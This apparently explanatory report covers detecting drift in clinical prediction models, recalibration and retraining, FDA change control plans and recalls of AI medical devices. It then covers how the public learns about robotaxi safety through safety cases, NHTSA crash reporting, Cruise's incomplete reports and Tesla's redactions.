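Drift is a distribution shift that develops while a model is in use. Teams can detect its effects directly by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to patients. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, explains that these outcomes are often unavailable during monitoring, so teams track the model's inputs and predictions instead.

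Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organisation, uses a model of hospitalisation risk to choose chronically ill patients for regular follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, its monitoring software detected a shift in the recorded values of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a simulation of what would have happened if nobody had corrected the values. After 18 months, risk scores would have been off by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1% for about 1%. Few of these errors would have changed which patients nurses followed up. The same shift in a more important input could have caused harm, and monitoring the inputs alone doesn't show whether a shift is harmful.

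Watching every input also produces false alarms. If a hospital tests each of a model's 91 inputs at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect four or five alarms per round even when nothing has changed. Monitoring the model's output reduces this problem, because changes in inputs that the model barely uses have little effect on the output.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested output monitoring on the records of 143,049 patients from the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. The monitored model used 91 inputs to estimate each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor compared the model's outputs for recent patients with those for earlier ones, so it did not require data on which patients had died. In the simulated deployment, it checked a 14-day window of patients that moved forward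 one day at a time.

The monitor detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP for heart failure and D-dimer for clots. The BNP shift came with a 0.26 fall in AUC for patients with nervous system diseases, and the D-dimer shift with a 0.11 fall for patients with tumours. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, the monitor found no shift. It also found none over the pandemic period as a whole, although it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A hospital that checked only once a year could have missed that shift.

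Drift is also harder to detect at a small hospital, because detection depends heavily on the number of patients. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found this with X-rays from before and after COVID-19 arrived.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, added a third signal, whether clinicians agreed with the model. They ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images from two trusts in Britain's National Health Service. At one trust, the monitor flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual, mostly because of real problems such as poor positioning. That number is not evidence of drift, because the researchers had set a threshold that would flag about 10% of images anyway.

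The researchers monitored the products' outputs by keeping a running total for each finding, such as a mass in the chest. The total grew when a product reported the finding more often than expected for patients of that age and sex. The totals for four findings crossed a limit, but some may have done so by chance, because the team tracked many totals without correcting for their number.

At the other trust, readers' agreement with the AI's output rose from about 70% to just over 80% across ten sessions. They may have learned when to trust the product, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The study could not determine which because it had no correct diagnoses to compare with the readers' decisions. The researchers also lost that trust's input and output data because the monitoring platform deleted it after 30 days. Some of the researchers work for the company that supplies the platform.

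### Why outcomes arrive late or not at all

A hospital usually knows within days whether a patient has developed sepsis, but a model's predictions of heart attacks over five years take five years to check. Some outcomes never appear in the hospital's records. A patient may go home, fall ill and go to another hospital, and if a model wrongly rates a scan as normal, doctors may not order the test that would reveal the mistake. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that finding the correct answer can also be costly, for example when experts have to review each case.

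*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured how delays in receiving outcomes affected the monitoring of a simulated classifier. The share of the classifier's alerts that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of the monitors that worked without outcomes gave a reliable signal. A monitor that received outcomes immediately raised an alarm soon after the decline began. It raised the alarm later when outcomes arrived a week late, and not at all when they arrived a month late. But the simulation covered only about 33 days, so with a month's delay the monitor received outcomes from only the first few.

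Some software estimates a model's accuracy before outcomes are known by assuming that the model is still well calibrated. If the patients the model flags have an average predicted risk of 40%, the software estimates that 40% of alerts are correct. If a new treatment then halves the true risk, the software still reports 40%, because its estimate comes from the model's own predictions. Hospitals most need these estimates when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that this is when they typically overstate performance.

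Even when outcomes exist, someone has to collect and examine them. Okunola writes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise to monitor models routinely. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study of people who work on hospital AI, describes a lack of anyone clearly in charge of monitoring.

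### When treatment changes the record

A model can appear less accurate the more its alerts help staff prevent deterioration. Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients and predicts an average risk of 40% for those it flags. Without extra care, 40 of them would deteriorate, but staff respond to the alerts and treatment prevents 20 of these cases. Another 30 patients deteriorate without an alert.

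| Measure | If nobody had acted on the alerts | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Average predicted risk of flagged patients | 40% | 40% |
| Correct alerts | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 57% (40 of 70) | 40% (20 of 50) |

The model now looks overconfident, because it predicted 40 cases and the records show 20. Its sensitivity also seems to have dropped, even though it flagged exactly the right patients for treatment.

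Retraining on these records can turn the apparent fault into a real one. The new model estimates such patients' risk at 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, it no longer flags them, staff don't give the extra care, and 40% of them deteriorate instead of 20%. The next records reflect this higher rate, so retraining again would bring the alerts back. A developer who retrained automatically could swing between a model that flags these patients and one that doesn't.

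This bias can also make a model look better than it is. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can turn a borderline patient into a recorded case. The alert then counts as correct partly because it went off. A hospital therefore can't correct its figures by assuming that treatment always makes a model look worse.

The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts at random from some patients and track what happens to them. To measure a risk of 40% to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs about 92 such patients (1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1²). In the example, about 18 of them would suffer a deterioration that treatment could have prevented. An ethics committee would have good reason to refuse this if the treatment is known to work. Random withholding is easier to defend when a model is new and nobody yet knows whether its alerts help. A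 hospital can get some of the same information by introducing the model one ward at a time and comparing wards, but patients on the last wards wait for any benefit.

Another method compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the threshold is a 30% risk, patients at 29% and 31% are nearly alike, but staff receive alerts only for the second group, so a difference in outcomes is roughly the effect of the alert. This method doesn't require withholding any alerts, but it needs many patients close to the threshold and provides little information about how alerts affect patients with a risk of 70%.

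Developers can also record who received which treatment and estimate the risk each patient would have had without it. This works badly if doctors respond to something the record doesn't contain, such as a patient's grey skin. Doctors treat the sickest patients first, so the treatment can appear useless or harmful. The simplest option is to retrain only on records from before the model was introduced or from hospitals that don't use it. Those records are free of the model's influence, but the older they are, the less they reflect current patients and care.

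### Recalibration, retraining and withdrawal

Recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its output. It uses the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which in a logistic regression is the score before the software turns it into a probability. The hospital compares past predictions with outcomes and fits two numbers, a and b:

logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_old)

With b = 1 and a = −0.75, every patient's logit falls by 0.75. A predicted risk of 20%, for example, has a logit of −1.39, which becomes −2.14, or a risk of about 11%. Changing b adjusts how spread out the predictions are. With b = 0.5 and a = 0, a risk of 5% becomes 19% and a risk of 80% becomes 67%. This correction suits a model whose predictions are too extreme.

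As long as b is positive, the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same, but the number of alerts may change a great deal. If the hospital keeps its alert threshold at 20% after setting a to −0.75, the model will flag only patients whose old risk was above about 35%. This in effect raises the threshold, so the hospital needs to decide whether it wants that change.

Recalibration can do harm if the hospital misjudges the cause of the problem. In the treatment example, setting a = −0.98 turns 40% into 20% and matches the records perfectly, but hides the risk that staff need to see. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues showing that calibration can get worse if a team mistakes a change in the inputs for a change in how common the disease is. Suppose a new laboratory machine gives readings that are too high, which inflates some patients' predicted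 risks. Lowering every patient's predicted risk would correct the average but understate the risk of patients who never had the test, so it is better to correct the readings.

If the model no longer ranks patients well, recalibration can't help, and the developer has to retrain it. Subasri and colleagues found that training on data from all seven hospitals, instead of only the academic or only the community ones, raised the AUC by about 0.04 at both types of hospital, although the gain varied widely among community hospitals. Retraining whenever the monitor detected a shift also improved performance during the pandemic. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* gives that improvement as 0.44 in AUC, which is hard to believe, since even a model that started at chance, with an AUC of 0.5, would have to reach 0.94.

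| Response | When it fits | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the input | A laboratory or software change has altered a reading | Finding the cause | Does not repair anything else |
| Recalibrate | The model ranks patients well but misstates their risk | Roughly 100 recent cases to get the average risk right to within 20% | Changes the number of alerts; can hide treatment effects |
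| Retrain | The model ranks patients poorly | Many more records, with reliable outcomes | Can introduce regressions; needs full testing |
| Withdraw | Errors are dangerous, or nobody knows the cause | Someone with authority to switch the model off | Patients lose the correct alerts too |

Withdrawal is the only one of these options that doesn't require knowing what caused the fault, so a hospital can use it while engineers investigate. But someone must have the power to order it, and Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a nonprofit that tests medical devices, advises hospitals to decide who before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) points out that a hospital needs to assign responsibility for overriding one output, for suspending a device across a unit and for deciding that it is safe to use again.

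### What a change control plan allows

If the FDA regulates a model as a medical device, a retrained version may need a new application unless a predetermined change control plan already covers the change. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which are a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. The agency issued a further version in August 2025, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain in detail. For a hypothetical sepsis model, the process might go as follows:

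1. **Permitted changes.** The developer lists specific changes that it can test, such as retraining on newer records or accepting readings from another type of monitor. It states whether each change will be automatic or manual, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at one hospital. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.
2. **Test protocol.** The developer specifies where new data will come from, which parts of the model may change and what result counts as a pass, perhaps a sensitivity of at least 80% at a specificity of 90%. It has to keep test patients separate from training patients and check that functions it did not mean to change have not deteriorated.
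3. **Impact assessment.** The developer sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including bias against particular groups, and then of all the changes together.
4. **Release.** If the new version passes, the developer documents the result, updates the labelling and tells users what has changed. It then monitors performance and returns to the old version if the problems it defined in advance appear.

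A developer will usually need to submit a new application if the new version fails the test or if it wants to make a change that isn't on the list. In the FDA's examples, the maker of a patient monitor could use its plan to retrain the monitor to give fewer false alarms, but not to add a claim that it predicts a new condition. The maker of an app that examines skin lesions could use its plan to support more smartphones with good enough cameras, but not to offer a version for patients.

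*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and the developer also checked that it was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. The second check is valuable because a new version can meet a fixed target and still be worse than the one it replaces. If the target is 80% and detection falls from 88% of cases to 82%, the new version passes despite missing 50% more cases.

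A plan also can't fix unreliable outcome data. If the old model prompted treatment that saved some patients, the test records will show that those patients did well, and a new version could pass because it has learned to miss them. The protocol should therefore specify how the developer will account for treatment.

### Why few devices have a plan

Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The count comes from *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) published in *JAMA Health Forum* in May 2026.

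Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found plans for only 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), the highest rate in any of these counts. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted only 15 AI devices with plans by the end of that year. These two counts can't both be right unless the papers define an AI device with a plan differently.

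The low numbers are surprising because a plan might save a developer about five months on each update. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The median time to clearance by this route was 151 days in 2024. Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, and they describe the remaining barriers as "unidentified".

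*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* suggests that manufacturers are unsure how to meet the FDA's expectations. Another likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the developer can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that developers of innovative products often can't foresee them. A company can anticipate retraining on data from newer patients, but not a new disease or a better type of model. For a company that rarely updates its product, writing and defending a detailed protocol may also cost more than an occasional new application. These explanations are plausible, but none of these studies tested them.

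The European Union is moving in the same direction. Its AI Act already lets developers make changes they defined in advance without a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform would add similar plans to the EU's medical device rules.

### What recalls reveal

Recalling a medical device can mean correcting it where it is or removing it. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices by November 2024. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all devices on the 510(k) route.

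Resolving the recalls took much longer. When the study ended, 108 were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall doesn't prove that hospitals are still using a faulty version, since a company may finish the repair before the FDA closes the case. By comparison, Waymo's school-bus and freeway updates each reached the whole fleet in about two weeks.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The most common problem reported for recalled devices was how people used them, which affected 12 devices. Devices with such reports had about 3.3 times the risk of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Companies had recalled 12% of devices that combined software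 with hardware, but only 2% of software-only devices. Many recalls of AI devices may therefore have little to do with the model.

In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) examined 162 recalls and found that manufacturers attributed 68 (42%) to software design and only seven to changes in the software. Another 37 were still under investigation. Software faults can also lie outside the model. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives examples such as scans that the software lost or sent to the wrong patient's record.

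Recalls are a poor measure of drift. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because it is not a reportable event. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. Many models could therefore have deteriorated unnoticed even if the recall rate is low.

### Updating many hospitals

Unlike Waymo, a medical developer has to persuade each customer to accept an update, which can take years. Some hospitals still ran the original Epic Sepsis Model three years after its replacement came out.

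Hospitals have reasons to delay updates. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends reassessing a model's performance after retraining, a change of threshold, or a change in how the software maps its inputs. An update may involve all three. A retrained model can give the same patients higher scores, so a hospital that keeps its old threshold may get twice as many alerts. Its staff then need to choose a new threshold, preferably after running the new version without showing clinicians its alerts.

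A small hospital can need years to measure a model's sensitivity precisely, so it may never fully test any version if the developer releases a new one every year. It can compare the old and new versions on the same stored patient records, which takes far fewer cases, but those records reflect the effects of treatment.

When hospitals update at different times, the developer has to support several versions of a model at once. If one version has a fault, the developer must work out which hospitals use it, and a repair for the newest version may not work in older ones. However, staggered updates also mean that a fault in a new version reaches only some patients before the first hospitals to install it report the problem.

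### When a supplier changes the base model

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper acknowledges that the supplier of a base model, rather than the device maker, may change the model, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The paper suggests that device makers could periodically repeat their benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and monitor for declining performance.

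An update can raise a medical model's benchmark score while making it less safe for some patients. Suppose a product answers 475 of 500 test questions correctly, then 480 after the supplier replaces the base model. The new model may have corrected 20 old mistakes and introduced 15 new ones. If most of the new mistakes concern children's doses, the product has become more dangerous for children despite its better score. The developer needs to compare the two versions question by question, paying particular attention to answers that used to be right.

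Reviewing samples can miss rare faults. If a change makes 1% of answers wrong and clinicians review 100 answers a month, they have a 37% chance of seeing none of the wrong answers in the first month (0.99¹⁰⁰). A contract that guarantees notice of changes and continued access to the old version gives the developer time to test a change before it reaches patients. Without such a contract, the developer may learn of the change only from its users.

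The FDA is also considering a voluntary programme in which suppliers would give it confidential information about their base models to use when reviewing products built on them. This could spare each developer having to obtain details that the supplier won't share. But because the information is confidential, it wouldn't help a hospital find out why a product has started to behave differently. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a change control plan doesn't permit unrestricted replacement of a model, so such a plan doesn't solve the problem either.

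### ECRI's monitoring project

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced a contract from the FDA to build a system for tracking how AI devices perform in American hospitals. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and analyse 12 months of data from the devices they use. It plans to publish the results on a website with performance dashboards, and it will test some devices itself. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so the project can cover only a small share of them in any depth.

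Pooling data from many hospitals addresses two of the problems above. It provides more cases than a small hospital could collect alone, and it can show whether a decline is limited to one hospital, which suggests a fault in that hospital's data, or appears everywhere, which suggests a fault in the device. With independent testing, hospitals also don't have to rely on the manufacturer's figures.

The project still needs good outcome data. If hospitals record outcomes late, or treatment has changed them, a national dashboard will show the same biased figures with narrower margins of error. Hospitals that volunteer may also be better at monitoring than those that don't. And if ECRI starts collecting data only after recruitment ends, it won't have a full year's worth until spring 2028.

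ECRI also has a faster but less systematic source of information. In August 2026, it extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover errors by AI tools, and it passes its findings to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety, 31% said they had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year, and 35% weren't sure whether they had. Reports can reveal a striking error within days, but clinicians who can't tell whether an output was wrong are unlikely to report it.

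## What the public record shows about driving systems

People outside a robotaxi company or carmaker have to judge how much control it keeps over its cars mostly from documents. The company writes nearly all of them, including the crash reports it files with the government. The table covers the six main kinds of document in the United States.

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | What it reveals about limits | What the company may withhold |
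|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The developer | Its own reviewers, sometimes a hired assessor | Known hazards and why the company considers them acceptable | All of it |
| Voluntary safety report | The developer | Nobody | A general account of design and testing | Anything |
| Owner's manual | The carmaker | Nobody in advance | Conditions in which the system may fail | How often it fails |
| Crash report | The manufacturer or operator | NHTSA, selectively | What happened in one crash | Software version, operating-domain status and narrative |
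| Recall filing | The manufacturer | NHTSA, which can question the remedy | A specific defect and its suspected cause | Supporting data |
| State permit record | The company and the state | The state agency | Where and in what conditions the cars may drive | Trade secrets in the application |

Recall filings usually give the most specific account of what a system does wrong. In its June 2026 filing, for example, Waymo gave two possible reasons why its cars entered freeway construction zones. But a company files a recall only after deciding it has a defect to report, so these filings reveal little about faults it has not found or does not consider defects.

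### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe its three parts in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is material such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

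Suppose a company claims that its robotaxis illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. It argues that a violation can happen in only three ways, whose probabilities add up to less than one in 10,000.

| How a violation could happen | Claimed maximum | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not recognise the bus's signals | 1 in 50,000 | Recordings of stopped buses |
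| The car recognises the signals but drives on | 1 in 25,000 | Replays and simulations with the complete software |
| A remote agent wrongly says the signals are off, and the car goes | 1 in 50,000 | Audits of agents' answers |

The three add up to one in 12,500, so the argument works if the evidence is good enough. By the rule of three, supporting the first row alone takes 150,000 recordings without a miss. Testing the main claim directly would take only 30,000 encounters without a violation, but the company would have to collect those on the road again for each new version, whereas it can reuse its recordings.

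A reviewer can now check the evidence, the argument and the claim for specific weaknesses. The evidence may be too narrow, for example if all the recordings come from sunny days. A gap in the argument can be harder to spot. Without the third row, the safety case would have missed the remote agent whose wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin. The claim may be too weak. A fleet that meets 2,000 stopped buses a week could pass about seven of them in a 36-week school year and still satisfy it.

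New evidence can overturn a safety case after a system is released. The 19 violations in Austin that Topka raised with Waymo in November 2025 would be a reason to reopen Waymo's safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases largely stop changing once engineers have validated a fixed design, but AI systems keep changing. Their paper is mainly about generative AI, but the point applies equally to a company that regularly updates its driving software.

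### UL 4600 and what companies have published

The standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, in 2020. It lists the topics a safety case must address, including hazards, sensors, machine learning, maintenance, and how people might misuse the vehicle. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements to check whether the claims still hold once the product is in use. It does not set a maximum crash rate or require specific road tests, so a company can follow the standard and still choose a weak safety target. However, the company has to state the target and defend it to an assessor.

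US federal law does not require companies to follow UL 4600 or publish a safety case. Waymo has published papers on how it builds its case and on its criteria for approving a release. Aurora, the driverless truck company, published a framework in 2021 that breaks its main claim into five parts, such as driving proficiently and failing safely. Neither company has published the full evidence, so outsiders can see whether the argument covers the right topics but not whether the test results support it. Tesla does not appear to have published a comparable account.

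A bill in Congress would require safety cases for driverless trucks. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the manufacturer would have to show that its system is at least as safe as a human-driven truck and can recognise school buses and emergency vehicles. The manufacturer would still certify its own system. A House committee approved the bill 62 to 2 in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Despite that headline, the full House had not passed the bill.

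### Safety reports, manuals and permits

Voluntary safety reports follow NHTSA's 2017 guidance, which suggests 12 topics but requires no test results. NHTSA later proposed AV STEP, a more demanding voluntary programme of evaluation and disclosure. It withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Carmakers are often franker in owner's manuals than in safety reports, because warnings help protect them in court. For the same reason, a manual may list every condition that could cause trouble, such as low sun, heavy rain or faded lane markings, without indicating which ones often do. Robotaxi passengers don't get a manual, but companies write guides for emergency crews. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that Tesla's guide to the Cybercab covers driving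 on highways and on city and rural roads, including in moderate rain, fog or snow.

State permit records are more useful because an agency can enforce what they contain. California publishes each company's operational design domain and reports of collisions. But companies can keep parts of their applications secret. In 2022 Waymo went to court to stop the state from releasing details, including how its cars handle emergencies and when humans step in, and a judge sided with the company.

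### The federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that happen while an automated or Level 2 system is on, or within 30 seconds of its being on. The current rules took effect in June 2025. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines, which run from when the company learns of the crash:

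| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
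| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. They also had to report every crash involving an automated system, however minor, and Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. That is a reasonable defence of the longer deadline. Dropping towing as a reason to report Level 2 crashes is harder to defend, because a crash can wreck a car without setting off an airbag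 or sending anyone to hospital.

NHTSA reviewed the order in May 2026 and kept it unchanged. The order expires in 2028, and the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects calls to collect mileage, on the grounds that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. Leaving mileage out of the order makes sense for an agency looking for individual faults, but it leaves everyone else without crash rates.

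Outsiders then have to estimate crash rates. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as human drivers. The estimate is based on 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 paid miles, including crashes in which somebody else hit a stationary Tesla. Allowing only for chance, the true figure could be anywhere between about 34,000 and 105,000 miles per crash. An early draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, another bill in Congress, would have required quarterly mileage reports (FreightWaves, *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, 2026). The version introduced in February 2026 would give companies up to 30 days after a crash to report it, or ten days after learning of it (FreightWaves, *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*, 2026).

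The order also misses failures that don't end in a crash. Companies don't have to report that a robotaxi passed a stopped school bus, entered a closed lane or blocked an ambulance if no crash resulted. Such failures were among Waymo's most serious recent problems, and the public learned of them through school districts, police, passengers and recalls. NHTSA says that reporting near misses would add to companies' workload, but it could limit the extra work by requiring reports only of specific events, such as passing a stopped school bus.

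A company also can't report a crash it doesn't know about. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. Ford already had a system collecting data to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not set it up to send crash data. Consumer Reports wants companies that are technically able to monitor their cars to be required to find and report crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition already covers information from any source, but that doesn't help when a company has received no information.

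A carmaker that collects more data can therefore look worse than one that collects less. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that, for this reason, the reports may not be statistically representative. Carmakers that collect data can still report crashes late. In August 2025, NHTSA began auditing Tesla after finding that the company had filed several reports months late, according to Mediafax's *Tesla este investigată pentru raportarea cu mari întârzieri a accidentelor*. Tesla blamed a data collection fault that it said it had fixed.

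### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the staff tried to play the full video but had internet problems, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not shown it that part of the video. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the complete footage on 13 October. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

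The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle with the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The total of about $2.1 million was tiny compared with the billions General Motors had invested in Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

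California has since given its officials more options. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue notices to companies whose driverless cars break traffic laws, and the Department of Motor Vehicles can now restrict part of a company's operations without suspending its whole permit. These rules responded to several years of robotaxi problems, including this crash. The federal reporting order became less demanding over the same period. A company must still send NHTSA important new information by the middle of the following month, but it no longer has to file an update after ten days.

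NHTSA has also declined to require independent checks of crash reports, which it says would slow reporting. It expects reports of about 9,000 crashes a year and compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. Requiring quick reports and then checking a random sample would avoid most of the delay. An outside reviewer with the full recording would probably have noticed what Cruise left out.

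### Redactions in Tesla's reports

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the system version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla withheld nearly all of this information for its Level 2 driver-assistance systems, including 99.9% of narratives. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost no narratives. Tesla accounts for about 85% of Level 2 reports, so the public has no description of most of these crashes.

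*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in October 2025, after Tesla Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona and other vehicles struck them. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged, which under the order can mean at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The system may have braked for something that wasn't there or stopped because the driver hadn't responded to warnings, or the driver may have stopped the car. Each explanation would call for a different repair, and the redacted reports don't show which is right.

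Tesla used to redact its robotaxi reports too, but in May 2026 it released the narratives of all 17 crashes up to March. The descriptions in Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* allow a rough count:

- In seven crashes, another road user hit a Tesla that was stationary or creeping forward.
- In eight, the Tesla hit a parked vehicle or a fixed object such as a pole, chain or kerb. Remote staff were driving in two of these, and one followed a punctured tyre.
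- In the other two, a car reversed into the Tesla's path and a dog ran in front of it.

These are Tesla's own accounts, but they are far more useful than the number 17. They show that other people caused many of the crashes, that the cars had trouble with small obstacles, and that remote driving carried its own risk. Electrek (2026) argued in July that disclosure had made Tesla's record look better.

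### Reasons for secrecy

Tesla argued that releasing its robotaxi crash narratives would cause it "financial harm" because competitors could use them to assess its progress. According to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, Tesla also believed the federal crash data could mislead consumers. Tesla has more cars with driver assistance than its rivals and detects more of its cars' crashes, so its concern about raw counts is fair. But publishing mileage and narratives would correct a misleading count better than hiding the details.

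Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but says that what happened in a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". Tesla's case for secrecy is weakest for its crash narratives, since other robotaxi companies publish theirs and still compete. Its case is slightly stronger for the software version, which could help a rival follow Tesla's development. But without the version, outsiders can't tell whether an update caused a new kind of crash.

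NHTSA says the law prevents it from releasing confidential business information. However, its chief counsel decides what qualifies, and anything a company asks to keep confidential stays secret until that decision. A company can therefore keep a narrative out of public view for years if nobody rules on its request. In a letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) asks why the agency lets Tesla withhold so much.

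In November 2026 the agency faced a larger request for confidentiality, covering Tesla's answer to 21 questions about how the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of the answer contains no information. Test methods may include trade secrets, but it is hard to see why Tesla could not disclose which standards it had tested physically and which only in simulation. Popa reports that the Dutch vehicle authority sealed its own safety review of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at Tesla's request.

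### What Waymo and Tesla make public

Waymo publishes considerably more than Tesla about crashes, but neither publishes much about other failures.

| Information | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless mileage | Regular totals | No comparable series |
| Robotaxi crash narratives | Published | Published since May 2026 |
| Driver-assistance crash narratives | Not applicable | Almost all redacted |
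| Safety compared with human drivers | Peer-reviewed studies that match crash types | Company statistics that mix crash types |
| How often cars need remote help | Withheld | Withheld |
| Failure rates at school buses or road closures | Not published | Not published |

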